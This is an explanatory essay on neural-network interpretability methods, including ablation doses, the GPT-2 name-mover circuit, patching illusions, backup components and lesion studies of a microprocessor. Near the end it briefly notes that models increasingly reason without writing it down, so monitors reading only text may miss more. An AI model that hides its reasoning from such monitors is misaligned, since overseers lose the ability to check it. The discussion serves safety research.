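Researchers also remove components by setting their activity to zero or to its average over many inputs, so the problem of choosing a replacement value returns. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure replacement values on a scale where 1 is the component's activity in the original run and −1 is its activity in the other run:

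dose = (replacement value − midpoint) ÷ half of (original activity − other activity)

If the two activities are a hypothetical 6 and 2, the midpoint is 4, and a replacement value of zero gives a dose of −2. Setting the component to zero therefore reverses the difference between the inputs and doubles it. If the component's average activity is 5, replacing it with the average gives a dose of 0.5, which keeps half of the difference.

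### A circuit that chooses a name

Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used a form of patching to study how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the lake, and John gave the map to". The right answer is the name that occurs only once, "Mary". They looked for the responsible attention heads, which are components that carry information from one word's position to another's, and worked backward from the output:

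1. They identified Name Mover heads, which copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence so that the model can predict it.
2. They searched for earlier heads that directly influence the Name Movers. For this they introduced path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another. It led them to the S-Inhibition heads, which keep the Name Movers from attending to the repeated name.
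3. They traced the signal back further, to heads that detect the repetition.

In forward order, the algorithm is simply to detect the repeated name, exclude it and output the other one. A fourth family of heads works against the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident and so reduce the penalty for its mistakes during training.

According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the four S-Inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, and the Name Movers are in layers 9 to 11. The signal between them is mostly about position. In the example above, it amounts to "ignore the second name". In "John and Mary went to the lake, and John gave the map to", the repeated name comes first, so copying the S-Inhibition heads' activity from this sentence into the original should make the Name Movers ignore Mary and favor John. Changing the words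 could not isolate this signal, because it would also change everything else the model computes from them.

Patching can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* warns that patching only some of the directions in a layer's activity can create an illusion, since the patch may work through a route that the model does not normally use. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to social emotions, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. For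 a circuit, researchers could repeat the search on a random network, as in the sanity checks for saliency maps.

### The other meaning of "counterfactual probing"

Some papers use "counterfactual probing" to mean editing a network's internal representation of an input. In these papers, a probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a noun is singular, from the network's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the representation contains the information, but the network may not use it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) adds that a powerful probe may reach high accuracy by learning the task itself.

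Two methods test whether the network uses the property. Amnesic probing erases it, and AlterRep changes it to a different value. Suppose a network represents "dog" as (3, 1), and the first number is positive for singular nouns and negative for plurals. Amnesic probing would change the representation to (0, 1), and AlterRep might change it to (−3, 1). If the network continues from AlterRep's edited numbers and predicts "are" instead of "is" as the next word, the first number influenced the prediction.

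Replacing "dog" with "dogs" in the input tests something similar, but it also changes the spelling and possibly the number of tokens. The internal edit avoids these side effects. But a reader can check that the sentence with "dogs" makes sense, whereas the representation (−3, 1) may be one that no sentence produces. The edited direction may also encode more than the intended property, just as rewriting a review may change more than the intended concept.

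### Backup components

Removing an important component may have little effect if others make up for it, just as deleting "horrible" from an input may not change the output if "dreadful" remains. Wang and colleagues found Backup Name Mover heads, which do not normally copy the name but start to do so when the regular Name Movers are removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same pattern in factual recall, where disabling one attention layer increased the effect of another.

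*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures this compensation by comparing a head's direct effect with the effect of removing it. In the paper's example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3. An experimenter who looked only at the removal would underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

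Backup components seem odd in a model that never suffers damage in normal use, and *The Hydra Effect* says that they look like a waste of parameters. Ahmad and colleagues propose that many of these components counteract the main component all the time. Suppose the head adds 0.5 and a later component subtracts 0.3 in response. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the total falls by only 0.2. These are the same numbers as in Rushing and Nanda's example, but no backup has switched on.

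To distinguish the two explanations, one has to weaken the main component gradually. A backup that switches on should stay at its usual level until some point and then rise, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion throughout. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers changed the dose in these neurons and measured the contributions of later components, fitting a straight line to each:

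contribution = constant + slope × dose

The slope reliably differed from zero for 68 of the 81 later components tested. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the main neurons. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, although another smooth curve might fit as well. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because the researchers selected components associated with words for truth or falsity. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the law, and all seven were counterweights.

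### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

We can test whether experiments like these lead to understanding by trying them on a device whose workings are already known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) chose the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. They simulated all 3,510 of its main transistors while it started the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Then they analyzed the simulation as neuroscientists would analyze a brain.

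In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Nearly half of the transistors made no difference. Disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to conclude that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need while starting and another did not. Forcing the transistors off instead might have given different counts, so even here the results may depend on the replacement value.

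The other methods also found patterns without explaining them:

- Some transistors' activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of the five examples shown was directly related to brightness.
- Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, but they were a by-product of the computation.
- A statistical test of which regions influence one another correctly found that the registers (small stores for numbers) affect the accumulator, which holds results. But for Pitfall it missed the influence in the opposite direction.
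- A method that summarizes the activity of all the transistors together picked out the clock signal and the signal for reading or writing memory.

Electrical engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from the registers to a circuit that does arithmetic. None of these methods revealed that, or showed how transistors form logic gates and how gates form adders. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from lesions if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them.

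Neuroscientists disagreed about the study. Anthony Zador told Science News (*What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*) that it expressed what most thoughtful people believed but hadn't said out loud. Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading", since a chip runs separate software while a brain's wiring changes as it learns. He told Live Science (*'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment*) that such different computers need different methods. Michael Lewicki, quoted by Communications of the ACM, objected that one group's failure doesn't mean a whole field would fail after decades of developing specialized tools.

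Grace Lindsay thinks artificial neural networks are a better test of a method than a chip is, because they share basic properties with brains and nobody knows their algorithms in advance. A researcher who already knows the algorithm may be guided toward it without noticing. Lindsay proposes judging a method by whether the explanations it suggests survive new experiments, which are easy to run on a network.

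In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared different lesions in a very small network that played Space Invaders. The intact network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves. Removing one neuron at a time suggested that neuron 0 hardly mattered. But cutting only the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Removing the whole neuron also cuts this connection, so the loss of something harmful must have offset the damage.

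When Fakhar and Hilgetag removed many combinations of neurons and calculated Shapley values, neuron 0 ranked first. They also traced a harmful influence to a connection into neuron 0 from an input neuron, which could explain the offset. But Shapley values don't show what neuron 0 does, so the researchers had to examine how the neurons inhibited themselves and one another to find out.

### Is an explanation of behavior enough?

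Changing the inputs is enough for many purposes. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier relies on snow can replace the snow and query the classifier, and the impossibility theorem for attribution scores doesn't rule out such a direct test. Access to the inside of a network also doesn't guarantee better predictions. For example, tools that read internal activity didn't help with CHIVE's claims. Boge and Mosig argue that scientists can use a model to learn about the world if they know which features it relies on, even if they don't know how it combines them.

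Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, reply that LIME and minimal edits can't predict how a system will behave in new contexts. They argue that such predictions require knowing how the system's parts work together. Two more small networks, C and D, illustrate the argument. C returns |a − b|, and D returns 1 − |a + b − 1|. If a and b can only be 0 or 1, the networks agree on all four possible inputs. For the new input (0.5, 0.5), C returns 0 and D returns 1. Researchers could predict this difference from the formulas, but not from the four earlier outputs.

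Kästner and Crook take a real example from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Sticking a label reading "phone" on an apple made CLIP classify the apple as a phone. A heat map could highlight the label but would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict.

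Two photographs, with and without the label, are arguably enough to demonstrate the fault, and a query would also have settled the case of (0.5, 0.5), but somebody has to think of those tests first. The strongest practical argument for studying mechanisms seems to be that it helps researchers choose which of the countless possible inputs to try.

Boge and Mosig's history of scurvy shows how a remedy can fail when no one knows how it works. James Lind demonstrated that lemons worked against scurvy, and the British navy began to issue them daily in 1797. For more than a century, the remedy still sometimes failed, because boiling the juice or storing it in copper made it much less effective, and West Indian limes were a poor substitute for lemons. No one could explain the failures until vitamin C was discovered, though fresh lemons had helped sailors long before then.

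Researchers at AI companies have recently become less ambitious about finding complete mechanisms. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress by experiment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main aim had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

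Anthropic still does not consider behavior sufficient. One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so monitors that read only its text may miss more. Another reason is that investigations of harmful actions often depend on what the model was "thinking" or which facts in its situation influenced it. Replaying an incident with one fact changed can test whether that fact influenced the model. To study what the model was "thinking", Lindsey's team looks at its internal activity, without waiting for a complete account of the network.

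Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire is more optimistic about full explanations. Many researchers had concluded that networks use the same neurons for unrelated concepts, which would make individual neurons nearly impossible to interpret. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they misread the early evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of them are with ordinary improvements to the design. Cammarata also reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of weights.

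If this holds up, it removes a major obstacle, but knowing what each neuron responds to is only part of understanding a mechanism. Jonas and Kording knew what every transistor did and how they were all connected, but their analysis still didn't find the adders.
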